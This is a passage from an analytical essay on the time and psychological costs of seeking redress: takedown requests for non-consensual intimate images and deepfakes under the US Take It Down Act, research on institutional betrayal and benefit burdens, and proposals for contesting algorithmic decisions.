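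The claimant then fills in the form. Her signature and contact details take a minute, but finding the exact address of each post takes longer. Orrick advises platforms to ask for links, post numbers and account names, which is sensible because a reviewer can act on a link at once. But the claimant has to collect them, and sometimes she cannot. Indicator notes that much of this material circulates in private groups and disappearing messages that victims cannot open. Reddit does not accept screenshots as evidence, so a woman whose friend has sent her a screenshot still has to find the post.

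The statement about consent can be one sentence, but platforms encourage claimants to write more. Snapchat tells people to "try to be as detailed as possible", and X asks for more details about what is happening. Harlan and colleagues see some value in this, because a free-text box lets people describe abuse that no menu covers. But they criticize platforms for not explaining whether the box is optional, whether a person or a machine will read the answer, or whether the answer makes any difference. Without that information, claimants will probably write a long account.

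The claimant then has to wait, and none of the seven platforms gave a clear timeline for resolving a report or a channel for follow-up questions. Meta promised to review reports "as quickly as possible", and X promised to notify people after "a few days", which is looser than the 48-hour limit now in law. The FTC wants platforms to give each request a number and tell people whether they have removed the image and, if not, why. This would save claimants a lot of chasing platforms for updates, but the Act itself does not require it.

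Older evidence suggests that people may have to report content repeatedly before a platform responds. In 2022 the British domestic abuse charity Refuge found that more than half of the people who had reported intimate image abuse to a platform received no response, and that 41% had reported content more than three times to get one. Harlan and colleagues cite these figures as background. The figures probably overstate the difficulty an average American claimant will face today, because they come from people reached by a domestic abuse charity in Britain, which had no 48-hour rule in 2022.

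Finally, she has to check that the image is gone, which can be difficult. TikTok and X told journalists that reported content would disappear from the feed of the person who reported it but stay visible to others. The other platforms did not explain what happens to an image during review. A woman who no longer sees the post on TikTok may believe it has been removed when it is only hidden from her. To be certain, she would have to look from another account or ask a friend to look. The Act allows a platform to leave the image up during review, provided it removes the image in time. Harlan and colleagues propose that platforms hide reported images from everyone immediately and review them afterwards.

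These steps complete one request to one platform. If the image is also on another platform, she has to start again with a different reporting menu.

### When the platform does nothing

If the image is still up after 48 hours, the claimant can complain to the FTC through a website it opened on 19 May 2026. She names the platform, gives the location of the image and describes her attempt to have it removed. One report can cover up to five images on the same platform, and the FTC says people don't need to list duplicates. She can also report a platform whose removal process is broken or impossible to find, and she can file for someone else with their permission.

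The complaint to the FTC does not get the image removed. The FTC tells consumers that only platforms can take images down and that its own job is to make sure they comply. It uses the reports to investigate. The removal section of the Act gives the woman no right to sue the platform and no compensation from it. A court that convicts the person who published the image must order restitution, but that requires a prosecution. The FTC's website therefore gives her one more form to complete, and if four platforms ignore her, she has to complete it four times. If the complaints lead the FTC to force a platform to change, the benefit comes later and goes mostly to other people.

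Whether they will is still uncertain. Before the deadline, the FTC's chairman wrote to 15 large companies, including Alphabet, Apple, Meta, TikTok and X, reminding them of their duties, and on 19 May the FTC (2026) began enforcing the rules. A day later it sent warning letters to 12 "nudify" websites, which turn ordinary photographs into sexual images, as JURIST's *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 ‘nudify’ websites* (2026) reported. In the template for those letters, which the FTC (2026) published, staff said they had reason to believe that the recipient was a covered platform and had no process for removal requests. They asked for a reply within 48 hours but stated that the letter was not a formal finding. The letters suggest that the agency will treat at least some toolmakers as covered, despite doubts about the definition.

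As of early December 2026, the FTC does not appear to have sued or fined any platform for breaking the removal duty. In October the FTC (2026) sued the operator of a paid service for allegedly misleading victims of sextortion (blackmail with intimate images) into believing that it would identify the criminals and stop the attacks. The case concerns deceptive advertising, but it shows what desperate claimants may pay for when the free route seems not to work. The agency's latest step on the Act itself was to announce a December information event for librarians, *Understanding the Take It Down Act* (2026).

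Criminal enforcement has moved faster. In June the Justice Department seized websites that published forged nude images of women, according to TechSpot's *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women* (2026). Cole (2026) reported in *First 'Take It Down Act' Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* that a court sentenced James Strahler in September to 15 years in prison for crimes involving real and AI-generated sexual images and threats of violence. The Act's maximum sentence for publishing an adult's image is two years, so much of his sentence presumably reflects other offences. Neither action helps a woman who is still waiting for a mainstream platform to answer her takedown request.

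Half a year is a short time for a federal investigation, and the lack of lawsuits could mean that most platforms are complying. Outsiders cannot easily find out, because the Act does not require platforms to publish figures on NCII. Of the platforms in the Harvard walkthrough, only X and Reddit reported NCII as a separate category. Reddit received 137,536 reports in the first half of 2025 and acted on 49.7% of them. Outsiders cannot tell from the published total whether the rest were duplicates, mistakes or valid requests that Reddit missed. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, told Indicator in May that she expected politically uneven enforcement, with few consequences for companies close to the administration, particularly X. There has been too little enforcement since then to test her prediction.

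Some sites will ignore any request. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2026) describes one that, as far as its researchers could tell, honours neither copyright notices nor requests under the Act and offers no formal way to make a request. Another site in the study gives contact details and keeps a list of people and publishers who do not want their material there. The researchers judged compliance largely by what each site displays, so the second site may comply less than it appears to. A claimant whose deepfake is on the first site spends almost no time on requests because she has no form to fill in, so a count of hours would miss her.

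### Counting the hours

When takedown requests work, the time a claimant loses depends on how many she has to make. In a hypothetical case, a deepfake of a woman appears on eight sites and is re-uploaded twice on each, for 24 uploads in all. She spends 40 minutes learning each site's process, 20 minutes on each request, and 10 minutes a week for 26 weeks checking whether the image has come back, a total of 17 hours 40 minutes.

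| Part of the work | Calculation | Minutes | What the Act changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning each site's process | 8 sites × 40 | 320 | Each site must explain its process in plain language, but can still have its own |
| Making requests | 24 requests × 20 | 480 | One request should cover identical copies already on that site |
| Checking for new copies | 26 weeks × 10 | 260 | Nothing |
| Total | | 1,060 | |

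The total is 17 hours and 40 minutes, more than two full working days. Even if the claimant could make each request in five minutes, the total would be 11 hours and 40 minutes, because she would still have to learn eight processes and keep checking.

The Act can save her the most time on the requests. If the re-uploads are exact copies and already on the site when she first writes, one request per site should deal with all three. That leaves eight requests instead of 24 and cuts the total to 12 hours and 20 minutes. If the plain-language notices also halve the time she needs to learn each process, the total falls to 9 hours and 40 minutes.

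This is the favourable case. In a worse one, the poster waits until the platform has removed the image and then uploads it again. The Act sets a deadline for removing copies after a request, but it does not clearly oblige a platform to keep the image from returning. The FTC only asks platforms to *consider* technology that would prevent this. A company that ignores the suggestion could argue that each new upload needs a new request, and the woman would be back near 24.

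The Act does little to reduce the number of sites she has to contact or the checking she has to do. A request binds only the platform that receives it, and no common form exists that all eight must accept. How often she checks affects how long the image is visible as well as how long she works. If she checks once a week, a re-upload can be online for seven days before she notices it, and for two more before the 48-hour limit requires the platform to remove it.

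Suppose all eight sites accepted one shared submission and used it to block re-uploads. She would spend 40 minutes learning one process and 20 minutes making one request, about an hour in total. The other 1,000 minutes in the example come from eight companies each running a separate process and leaving her to watch for new copies. An hour is a best case, because a cautious person would keep checking for a while, and 26 weeks of checks would add 4 hours and 20 minutes. But the comparison is a fair measure of what co-operation between platforms could save.

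### One fingerprint for many sites

Something like the shared submission already exists. StopNCII, run by the British charity South West Grid for Learning (SWGfL), lets adults report an image to many companies at once without sending it to any of them. The woman selects the image on her own device, where software calculates a hash, a short code derived from the file. Only the hash leaves the device. Participating platforms compare it with the hashes of pictures on their services and can remove or block any matches. Minors can use a similar service from the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, an American non-profit.

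SWGfL's *The Take It Down Act Comes into Force* (2026) presents this as a way for platforms to meet their duty to find identical copies, which is hard to do by hand. The charity has an interest in saying so, but the FTC gives similar advice and suggests that platforms share the hashes of images they have removed. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, recommended automated detection in May 2026. Meta has gone further and announced that it will send StopNCII the hashes of images it has verified as non-consensual, even when the victim has never used the service. If other companies do the same, one successful request on Facebook could block the image elsewhere with no further work from the victim.

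For now, StopNCII usually adds a step for victims. The FTC tells them to report the image to the platform and then create a case with StopNCII. Participation by platforms is voluntary. Most of the seven platforms in the Harvard walkthrough take part, but most platforms overall do not, and a site that depends on nonconsensual intimate images for its traffic has no reason to join. The hash cannot be used to find copies in private or encrypted channels, or to learn where else the image might be.

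Altered copies of a deepfake can escape hash matching. With an exact hash, any change to the file produces a completely different code, so a copy that somebody has cropped or just saved again at lower quality no longer matches. A perceptual hash summarises the broad pattern of light and dark in a picture, so similar pictures get similar codes, and the platform counts two pictures as a match when their codes differ by less than a set amount. Resizing a picture usually changes the pattern little, but heavy cropping, mirroring or a large caption can change it enough to avoid a match. A platform can loosen the threshold to catch more altered copies, but it will then also catch more pictures unrelated to the victim.

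Harlan and colleagues list the practical results, and StopNCII's staff checked the list for accuracy. Screenshots and AI-altered variants may each need a separate hash. Video matching has to be precise, so the hash of an original video will not catch an edited version. In the invented example, a poster who crops each re-upload differently could get around both the hash and the Act's rule on *identical* copies, and the woman would again have to send 24 requests.

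A newly generated deepfake is harder to detect than an altered copy of an existing one. Given the same holiday photograph of a woman a second time, a nudify tool can produce a different body in a different pose against a different background. The two deepfakes share little except her face, and a hash describes the whole picture without recording who is in it. A platform could look for the face instead, but it would have to store a template of her face and compare it with other people's uploads, which many victims would not want from a company that had just been showing the deepfake. Harlan and colleagues warn that perpetrators who notice a victim's efforts can quickly make and post new variants. Each one takes the poster minutes, but the woman has to find and report it, and the platform then has another 48 hours to remove it.

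Hash matching also suits leaked photographs better than deepfakes because people can only hash a file they have. A woman whose former partner publishes a picture she once sent him may still have it on her phone. A woman shown in a deepfake never had the file, so she has to go back to the post and save a copy to her own device before she can make a hash.

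## Psychological costs: when the process adds to the harm

When the woman goes back to the deepfake to make a hash, her distress has two causes. The original harm is the distress she would feel about someone making and publishing the image even if redress were instant and effortless. The psychological costs of the process are the further distress that comes from seeking redress, in her case from having to handle the image herself.

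It matters whether distress comes from the original harm or from the redress process, because an organisation can only redesign its own process. A better complaint form cannot undo the posting of an image, but it can spare the claimant from looking at it five times. The two sources are harder to separate when a platform leaves a reported image up during its review, because the poster caused the exposure and the platform prolongs it. The distress of those extra days is best counted as harm from the process, since a different review procedure would have prevented it.

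One way to detect harm added by the process is to observe people who go through it without having suffered the original harm. *An AI-Based Approach to Early Reporting and Justice Initiation* describes a study in which volunteers pretended to report non-consensual pornography. They felt what the paper calls "white-page anxiety" when they had to describe the abuse in an empty text box. Because the volunteers were pretending, the study cannot show how large the added harm is for real victims, who have far more to describe.

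### Thirteen accounts of reporting

For *Platforms as Crime Scene, Judge, and Jury*, Li, Kennon and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 adults in the United States between April and August 2025 about reporting non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) to platforms. The interviews lasted 106 minutes on average, and a consultant with crisis counselling training sat in. The main incidents dated from 2011 to 2024. Five participants were minors at the time, and two were still filing reports when interviewed.

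All of this happened before the Take It Down Act's removal duty took effect, so nobody could invoke the 48-hour limit. Most of the accounts concern real photographs that other people stole, shared or threatened to share, and deepfakes come up only in passing.

Participants had to look at the images again to get them removed. Somebody stole one participant's nude photographs in a Snapchat breach and posted them with identifying information. The participant no longer had copies, so they had to find the pictures on the site, take screenshots and submit them to Google, while worrying that somebody might hack Google too. They deleted the screenshots after each report, but had to repeat the process five more times when a report failed or the images came back. Some people searched through dozens of pages of other victims' images to find their own. A woman looking for a deepfake of herself would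 face the same search.

Reporting also felt dangerous. One man had received his own intimate photo on Instagram from someone threatening to spread it. He was afraid that a slip while reporting, such as an accidental "like", would notify the abuser. For another participant, sensible ways of coping with the abuse obstructed redress. She had blocked and unblocked her abuser on Reddit to protect herself, and found that this stopped her from reporting him. On Discord, she had deleted abusive messages she could not bear to reread, and so lost the evidence she needed for a report.

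Participants complained most often of getting no answer, or one that came too late to help. One woman's photo stayed on Tumblr for two weeks, and by then other people had shared it so widely that she concluded "this is my life forever now". Participants became more anxious when content stayed visible during a review, because they knew people were still viewing and downloading it. Those who did get a reply often received an automated one, with no way to ask a question.

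Many participants filed repeated reports. The participant with the Snapchat photos completed Google's form four to six times, roughly every two or three days. Another, whose abuser ran an impersonation account on Instagram, reported it daily and asked 10 to 15 friends to do the same, which meant more people knew about it.

Some platforms rejected the complaint or punished the person who made it. Instagram told a woman that accounts using her nude photos as a profile picture did not break its rules. Discord moderators banned a participant for "teen self-endangerment" after she reported somebody for soliciting sexual images from her when she was a minor. When she later reported to Reddit, she left out parts of her story because she feared another ban. A platform that punishes a claimant may therefore get a less detailed report the next time and reject it for that reason.

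Several participants ended up posting less or leaving the platforms. One gave up all her Meta accounts, which she said she had poured her life into. Leaving can protect a person's peace of mind, but for people who used these services for work, friends or art, it is a further loss that a takedown doesn't repair.

A few participants had better experiences, which is evidence that some of the distress was avoidable. The participant who had to keep returning to Google liked its confirmation emails and its notices about which pages had come down, even when it refused a request. A teenage volunteer moderator removed the Discord participant's abuser within hours. The few who could afford a lawyer said they were relieved to hand over the follow-up, although platforms sometimes resisted the lawyers too.

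The Act should reduce some of this harm. Leaving an image on Tumblr for two weeks after a valid request would now be a breach. But claimants still have to find the image, and platforms may still tell them little, since Harlan and colleagues found that most were not transparent about content removal. The Act also won't relieve one man's fear of pressing the wrong button.

### Institutional betrayal

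Li and colleagues interpret these accounts through institutional betrayal, a psychological theory developed for universities, churches and the military. In *Institutional Betrayal*, Smith and Freyd define the term as harm that an institution causes, by acting or failing to act, to somebody who trusts or depends on it. Their main example is a student who reported a sexual assault by a football player at the University of Notre Dame. The campus police failed to act when they waited two weeks to interview the player. The university's later decision to deny her parents access to the records was an act.

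The theory requires trust *or* dependence, so it can also apply to people who expect little from an institution. A woman who distrusts the courts still needs one to get a divorce. The participants who had no faith in platforms reported to them because nobody else could delete the images. The man whose benefit claim failed depends on the benefits agency in the same way.

Researchers usually measure institutional betrayal with a questionnaire, the IBQ-2. It has 12 items, and respondents rate each on a scale. They cover whether the institution:

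- failed to take steps to prevent the experience, made it seem normal or made it more likely (items 1 to 3);
- made it difficult to report, responded inadequately or mishandled the case (items 4 to 6);
- covered it up, denied it, punished the person for reporting it or suggested that it might damage the institution's reputation (items 7 to 10);
- left the person feeling no longer valued as a member, or made it difficult to remain one (items 11 and 12).

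Further questions ask about trust in the institution and whether the person still belongs to it.

In the NCII study, Li and colleagues used the questionnaire's 12 items as a checklist for coding the transcripts. They found evidence for nearly all of them, especially difficulty in reporting and inadequate responses. Participants did not fill in the questionnaire themselves, so there are no scores to compare with those of students or soldiers. Coding from a list of betrayals also makes it easy to find betrayal. Under the original version's scoring rules, a single "yes" was enough, whether it was for a slow reply or a deliberate cover-up.

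Even so, institutional betrayal theory adds to research on the psychological costs of administrative burden, which usually describes how the claimant feels. It offers a reason why the same delay may hurt more when it comes from an organisation that had promised to help. Participants said they had expected Instagram or Reddit to deal with the matter quickly, and some felt hopeful when they first handed it over. Under the theory, leaving a platform also counts as damage caused by the platform's response, while a company's figures might show only a closed account.

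But the questionnaire is too broad to measure added harm by itself. The first three items concern what an institution did before anyone complained. A platform that recommends intimate images to more viewers is contributing to the original harm, and a better complaints process would not fix that. One statistical evaluation supports this division between conditions that promote victimisation and responses to it. Researchers generally advise using the whole questionnaire, but anyone evaluating a redress process should report the items on responses separately.

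Better evidence that institutional responses affect health comes from research on military sexual assault. Smith and Freyd cite a study in which women veterans who had been sexually assaulted in the military reported more health difficulties than those assaulted in civilian life, even after the researchers controlled for the number of assaults. The researchers did not measure betrayal directly but assumed that people who depend on the military for their safety and their job will feel more betrayed by it. Other differences between the two groups could explain part of the gap.

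### Fear that stops people complaining

Li and colleagues could only study people who had at least started to report. Others expect the process to hurt them and never begin. For *Perception of Deepfakes among Bangladeshi Women* (2026), Sultana, Saha and colleagues interviewed 15 women aged 18 to 45 in Bengali about deepfakes.

Riya, a 23-year-old university student whose name the researchers changed, was active in several student organisations until peers circulated sexual images manipulated to show her face. The organisations did not support her, and she came under pressure to resign from all of them. Her mother told her to give up her studies. She wanted legal help but thought the police could not identify the culprits. She also feared that a complaint would attract the media and provoke retaliation.

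Other participants expected the same treatment. One said that police officers look at a woman who reports a fake video "like it's your fault" and ask why she had put photos online at all. Another could not imagine explaining a deepfake to her parents, because her family did not discuss sex. Women expected to be blamed even when everybody knew the image was fake, so proving that it was AI-generated would not necessarily spare them. Many concluded that silence was safer than reporting.

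Much of this stigma is part of the original harm, since it comes from relatives, classmates and neighbours who see the image. The process adds to it when a police officer repeats the accusation or a complaint makes the image better known. Organisations can reduce this added stigma. Sultana and colleagues suggest making moderation less like an interrogation and letting a third party vouch for the victim, so that she can challenge the content without identifying herself in public.

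The participants all had some internet access, and not all of them had been targeted by a deepfake. The study records what they feared and reported, but their accounts were not checked against how the police or platforms behave. It is strong evidence that fear can deter complaints, but weak evidence of how often it does. Even if the fears were exaggerated, a woman who believes them will stay silent, so an organisation that has improved its process has to persuade people that it has improved before they will use it.

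### Does a lighter process make people feel better?

If the process causes distress, reducing its demands should reduce that distress. A lockdown in Denmark created an unplanned test of this. The prime minister announced it on 11 March 2020, and from the next morning the state suspended all its usual demands on unemployed people, including weekly job applications, record-keeping and compulsory meetings. Baekgaard, Sass Mikkelsen and colleagues (2021) were running surveys at the time, which they report in *Reducing Compliance Demands in Government Benefit Programs Improves the Psychological Well-Being*.

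The best of the three studies covered 784 people on social benefits. The researchers had already randomly assigned the survey invitations to three dates, two before the suspension and one after it, so any difference between the groups was unlikely to come from who chose to answer early. People who answered after the suspension reported less stress and more control over their lives. A larger before-and-after comparison of unemployment insurance recipients had similar results, as did an experiment in which a random half of respondents read about the suspension before answering.

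The effects were small, between 0.12 and 0.21 standard deviations. The researchers think much of the stress came from being unemployed, which the suspension did not change. They also found no convincing effect on stigma, with only the experiment giving some sign of one. They conclude that stigma probably comes more from being a benefit recipient than from the demands.

That conclusion fits the split between original and added harm. A shorter form would probably give the woman with the deepfake more control and less stress, but it would not change what her colleagues think of her. There is reason to expect larger effects for her than for the Danish jobseekers, who did not have to look at a picture of their own abuse each week to keep their benefits. The Danish researchers also thought demands might matter more where people already feel stigmatised, though they did not test this.

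The five-country survey by Baekgaard and colleagues, published in *Public Administration* in 2025, presents a different challenge, because people reported more positive than negative feelings about administrative tasks. Respondents rated how happy, confident and hopeful they had felt, and how frustrated, ashamed, stressed and worried. The researchers subtracted the negative average from the positive one, which gave a score from −6 to +6. Care work scored highest, at up to 1.4. Benefits scored lower, and in the United Kingdom the score was negative, at −0.12. Women, people in poor health and people short of money felt worse than others in every type of task.

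These results do not transfer well to people seeking redress, because the survey had no category for complaints or appeals. The nearest item, resolving tax issues, was combined into a general score for tax. Respondents rated only tasks they had done, so the results leave out people who avoided a task out of fear. The researchers speculate that people feel better about time-consuming tasks the more voluntary they are, and someone who needs a deepfake removed did not choose the task. Still, the survey is a reason not to assume that paperwork always makes people miserable. A claimant who is hopeful and gets a prompt answer may come away feeling better.

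Injured people who claim compensation are a closer comparison, because somebody has harmed them and they are asking for a remedy. In Australia, people who claim for road injuries tend to recover less well than people with similar injuries who do not claim. *Differences in perceived fairness and health outcomes in two injury compensation systems* gives two explanations. Claimants may have a financial reason not to get better until the case ends, or the process may make them ill through repeated medical assessments, delays, paperwork and impersonal communication. Researchers call the second explanation "secondary victimisation".

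A third possibility is that people who claim were already worse off. *The association between seeking financial compensation and injury recovery* found no difference in health before the injury between claimants and non-claimants, but reports that its measures may have missed something. It also notes that many of the differences in recovery may matter little clinically. *The perceptions and experiences of people injured in motor vehicle crashes* cites evidence that a person's earlier mental health affects how stressful they find the claim.

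The design of the scheme also seems to matter. According to *Prognostic Role of Demographic, Injury and Claim Factors*, people in no-fault schemes, which pay without proof that someone else was to blame, judge the process fairer and have better health than people in fault-based schemes. The schemes also differ in other ways, including what they pay, so procedure alone does not explain the gap.

This research supports the claim that a redress process can add to harm, but it also gives reason to doubt any estimate that ignores how people felt beforehand. It also shows that the outcome matters. *Psychosocial impacts of post-disaster compensation processes*, a review, reports that stress among people suing over the 1989 Exxon Valdez oil spill was highest in 2006, when a ruling halved the punitive damages. Even a polite, simple process may be painful if it ends in refusal.

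### What researchers can measure

Survey questions about most of these feelings already exist. The Danish researchers asked people whether they slept badly, hid their benefit status from new acquaintances or felt in control of their lives. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Measuring psychological burdens in access to U.S. social programs* (2024) proposes its measures of stress and stigma among food assistance applicants as a model for federal agencies. Researchers would have to adapt the wording for claimants and add questions about re-exposure to the images and fear of the abuser, which benefits researchers have had no reason to ask.

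Harm added by the redress process is harder to measure than distress, because a single survey after the event records the original and added harm together. A platform could ask claimants a few optional questions when they file and again when the case closes, but distress may rise in the meantime because the image has spread. A comparison group solves this. If a platform gave progress updates to a random half of its claimants, any average difference in distress between the halves would be the effect of the updates. A platform should not test something it already knows to be harmful, such as leaving images up for longer, but it could introduce improvements in stages and compare people on either side of each change, as the Danish researchers did.

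Until somebody does this, the interviews remain the most direct evidence. If a problem affects one claimant in five, a random sample of 13 would include at least one affected person about 95% of the time (1 − 0.8¹³). A small study is therefore good for discovering common problems, but it is bad for measuring how common they are, and it would usually miss a problem that affects one claimant in fifty.

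Li and colleagues recruited the 13 participants through Instagram advertisements, university participant pools, social media accounts popular with survivors and an advocacy organisation, so the sample was not random either. They sought many people with long experience of reporting, which probably makes the average case look worse than it is, though three participants had finished within about 12 hours. The sample also leaves out people who gave up before starting, whose experience may have been worse in a different way.

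A separate American study of survivors of online sexual abuse also had 13 participants, all of whom met barriers to justice, according to Ms. Magazine's *Raped, Recorded, Shared—Then Abandoned by the System* (2026). The agreement between these two small studies makes it less likely that either found only unusual cases, but both relied on people willing to talk to researchers about abuse. *Traces of Abuse* (2026) cites a survey of 16,000 people in which 22.6% had experienced image-based sexual abuse, but nobody knows how many of them tried to report it or what happened when they did.

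The mechanisms probably also apply to victims of deepfakes, since a platform that makes people find, open and submit an image exposes them to it again, whether a camera or a model produced it. The frequencies do not generalise, and the accounts offer little evidence about the man with the mismatched earnings, who has no image to revisit and no abuser to alert. His position is closer to that of the Danish jobseekers, except that he is contesting a mistake by the organisation that will judge his appeal.

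## What the claimant has to prove

To win his appeal, the man with the mismatched earnings has to complete the form and persuade the agency that its decision was wrong. The burden of proof is the legal duty to prove a fact, and whoever carries it loses if the evidence is missing. Administrative burden is the time, effort and expense of going through the procedure, whatever anyone has to prove.

Either burden can be heavy while the other is light. Under the Take It Down Act, the woman with the deepfake has to state in good faith that she did not consent, so she has almost nothing to prove, but she may still spend two working days on requests. The man might get a one-page appeal form on which he has to explain why the decision is wrong. To do that, he needs to know where the two earnings records came from, which one the software relied on, and whether a corrected record would have changed the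 result. The agency and its contractor have this information, but he doesn't. He can ask for his file, chase a former employer for old payslips, pay somebody who understands the software, or guess. A claimant who has to prove a fault in a system he cannot inspect therefore faces a lot of work or expense, however simple the form is.

### Who wins when the evidence is hidden

In *Beyond Explanation*, Stewart (2026) compared 168 challenges to algorithmic decisions between 2012 and 2025, about four-fifths of them American. The cases concern jobs, housing, health care, policing, benefits, credit and online platforms. Stewart found them in legal databases, regulators' enforcement records and lists kept by journalists and advocacy groups, and included only those where an algorithm played a material part in a decision against someone.

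Stewart then recorded how much evidence the challengers obtained. With full access, they had the input data, the outputs, and either the system's logic or enough comparable cases to argue from. With partial access, they had only outputs or patterns in aggregate data. With no access, the system stayed opaque throughout. A challenge counted as successful if it led to a settlement of at least $50,000, a judgment, a court order or a formal finding by a regulator.

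Of the 120 cases that had ended, challengers with some access to evidence won 101 of 109, and those without any won 1 of 11. The one won without access was in California, where the state reversed mass lockouts from unemployment accounts after a public outcry. The quality of the explanation made hardly any difference. Among challengers with access, 94% won whether they had received a detailed explanation or none. Four challengers got a detailed explanation but no evidence, and all four lost.

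Stewart describes these cases as passing through a procedural gate, where the challenger must be able to get evidence, and a doctrinal gate, where the law must recognise the claim. The American employment regulator passed both when it obtained $365,000 from iTutorGroup, a tutoring company, because the company's output data showed that its software had filtered out older applicants. Eric Loomis, a defendant in Wisconsin, failed at the procedural gate. The court that sentenced him had used a risk score from a commercial tool called COMPAS, and he could not check how the tool weighed his answers or compare himself with similar defendants. The state's supreme court upheld the use of the score in 2016.

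Six cases against platforms, including *Gonzalez v. Google* and *Force v. Facebook*, failed at the second gate. Stewart codes all six as having full scrutiny of the algorithm and attributes the losses to Section 230, the American law that shields platforms from liability for what their users post. "Full scrutiny" is probably generous, because American courts often rule on Section 230 at the start of a case, when they assume that the plaintiff's allegations are true, so judges can discuss an algorithm that nobody has tested. The case list also attributes one of the six losses, *Twitter v. Taamneh*, partly to anti-terrorism law. Still, better evidence cannot save a claim that the law does not allow. A woman who sued a platform for showing a deepfake that somebody else had posted would face the same defense.

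The gap between 93% and 9% does not show how much access to evidence would help the next claimant. Stewart acknowledges this and gives three reasons: lawyers turn down cases they cannot prove, judges may grant access more readily in strong cases, and companies settle when the documents would embarrass them. Stewart also coded borderline cases as partial access when the challengers could make a specific, testable claim about the system, and as no access when their complaint was general. Specific complaints are more likely to succeed anyway, so the measure of access partly reflects the strength of the case.

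The data also have some flaws. One person coded all the cases, although a second pass over 50 of them two weeks later gave the same access rating for 47. The number of finished cases without access is 11 in one table and 13 in another. The text discusses three failures as cases with access, but the appendix lists them as having none. Some cases are not disputes with a claimant, such as Amazon's decision to drop its own hiring tool after an internal audit. Three of the losses without access were lawsuits by Uber and Lyft drivers that ended because the drivers had signed arbitration agreements, and better evidence about the algorithm would not have changed that.

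The study is more useful on who gets evidence. By one of its counts, government agencies had access to evidence in all 34 of their finished cases, while people with private lawyers or no lawyer lacked it in 9 of 32. Cases without access were also more often unresolved, at 17 of the 28 in the sample, compared with 31 of the 140 with access. Selection effects cannot easily explain away this unfairness. A claimant with a good case should not lose because she could not afford the lawsuit needed to see the evidence.

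### Running the decision again

In American courts, a claimant usually gets the other side's evidence through discovery, in which each party has to hand over relevant documents. Discovery starts only after someone files a lawsuit, takes months or years, and in practice requires a lawyer. Stewart proposes a cheaper right called counterfactual interrogation, which lets the claimant choose which inputs to change, re-run the decision, and see whether the result changes. Many companies already offer explanations such as "you would have been approved with a higher income", but in those the company chooses the input.

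The right would apply whenever an algorithm played a material part in a decision against the claimant. She would have 30 days to ask for access and could submit up to 50 altered versions of her case. For each one she would see the score, its margin of uncertainty and her ranking, but not the model's inner workings. The organisation would have to use the version of the model that made the original decision. If it had not kept that version, the presumption would favour the claimant.

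Suppose a lender approves applicants who score 0.60 or more, and a woman who has asked for €10,000 scores 0.52. She runs four tests.

| Change to her application | New score | Result | What she learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove a missed payment that belongs to someone with the same name | 0.66 | Approved | The wrong record caused the refusal |
| Use the postcode of the next district | 0.61 | Approved | Her address was enough to sink the application |
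| Give her salary per year instead of per month | 0.53 | Refused | Nothing, since a shift this small is probably noise |
| Ask for €8,000 | 0.63 | Approved | How to get a loan, but not whether the refusal was wrong |

The first test gives her a strong appeal, although she still has to show that the missed payment is not hers, perhaps with a letter from her bank. The second puts the burden on the lender, because under Stewart's proposal any change that turns a refusal into an approval is a ground for appeal, and the lender must then justify the difference. The lender might succeed, and an adjudicator would have to decide whether a postcode should count. Without the tests, she would have known only that the lender had refused her because of her "credit history and other factors".

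A simpler objection than gaming or secrecy is that some people would win an appeal by luck. Stewart estimates from informal tests that results for equivalent inputs normally vary by two to five percentile points, so an applicant just below the cutoff could cross it by rewording her job title. Nearly every borderline applicant would then have a ground for appeal. That may be fair, since borderline decisions are the least certain, but it would create a lot of work for adjudicators.

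People could also use the tests to learn how to cheat. Stewart replies that 50 queries are too few to map a system with dozens of inputs, and that American civil rights groups have sent matched pairs of applicants to landlords since 1968 without teaching anyone to game the housing market. Stewart accepts that this reply is weaker for fraud detection, where a licensed representative would run the tests instead. This exception could apply to the man with the mismatched earnings, because an agency can describe almost any check on a claim as fraud detection. The limits also need work, because the appendix suggests a cap of ten queries a month across all of a person's applications but says that the standard set of discrimination tests takes 10 to 15.

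Organisations could also cheat by running a fairer model in test mode than in real decisions, as some carmakers did with emissions tests. A claimant could not detect this herself. Stewart proposes that regulators make unannounced checks and compare the logs of test and live decisions.

Trade secrets are less of an obstacle here than in discovery because the lender reveals scores but not code. A determined competitor might still learn something from the scores, which is one reason for the limit on queries.

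Stewart estimates the cost of testing by comparing it with credit report disputes. Americans file about 8 million of these a year, and each costs $5 to $10 to handle, for a total of $40 million to $80 million. From this and similar figures for data requests in Europe, Stewart expects testing to add a single-digit percentage to the cost of running a system. Nobody has built such a testing service at scale, and keeping old versions of a model in working order may cost more than handling a dispute or data request.

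For claimants, the harder part is deciding what to test. The loan applicant had to suspect that her postcode mattered before she could try changing it. In housing cases, trained testers usually do this work. Stewart proposes a standard set of tests that would run automatically on request and produce a plain-language report, so that the minimum effort would be close to that of ordering a free credit report. If lenders had to run the standard tests, a good part of the compliance cost would shift back to them.

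### When equally good models disagree

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, reach a similar conclusion through a different argument. They ask when a lender's own standards would oblige it to reverse a decision. A lender wants to refuse people who will not repay, and accepts some risk of error by setting a threshold. An applicant has grounds to challenge a refusal if she would have repaid, or if her true details, correctly assessed, put her above the threshold.

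Explanations rarely show either. Suppose that LIME, a common tool for estimating what pushed a score up or down, indicates that asking for a *larger* loan would have improved her chances. That looks absurd, and if her intuition is right, the model is wrong about somebody like her, though it may still be right about her. Almost every model makes some errors, so the lender can admit that the result is odd and still refuse the loan. Freiesleben and his co-authors prove versions of this for three popular explanation methods: even when the applicant's intuition is correct, a conflict between it and the explanation establishes only that the model is wrong about some similar applicant.

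She can also offer evidence about her own case. She can show that the lender used wrong data, and Freiesleben and colleagues would let her query the model to see whether the correct data would have changed the answer, much as Stewart proposes. Or she can present relevant facts that the model did not use. For example, a student flagged for cheating by software might produce dated drafts and handwritten notes.

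Their third form of evidence is predictive multiplicity, which means that equally good models can disagree about one person. Suppose the lender's engineers train ten models on the same past loans with the same method. The models differ only in arbitrary details, such as the random numbers that start the training, and each makes the correct prediction for 85% of past borrowers. All ten agree on most applicants, but six would refuse one woman and four would approve her, and the lender happens to be using one of the six.

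If she should be refused, four of the ten models are wrong about her. If she should be approved, six are. Either way, a model picked at random from the ten had at least a 40% chance of being wrong. In general, the smaller of the two shares is the lowest possible chance of error:

minimum chance of error = min(share that approve, share that refuse)

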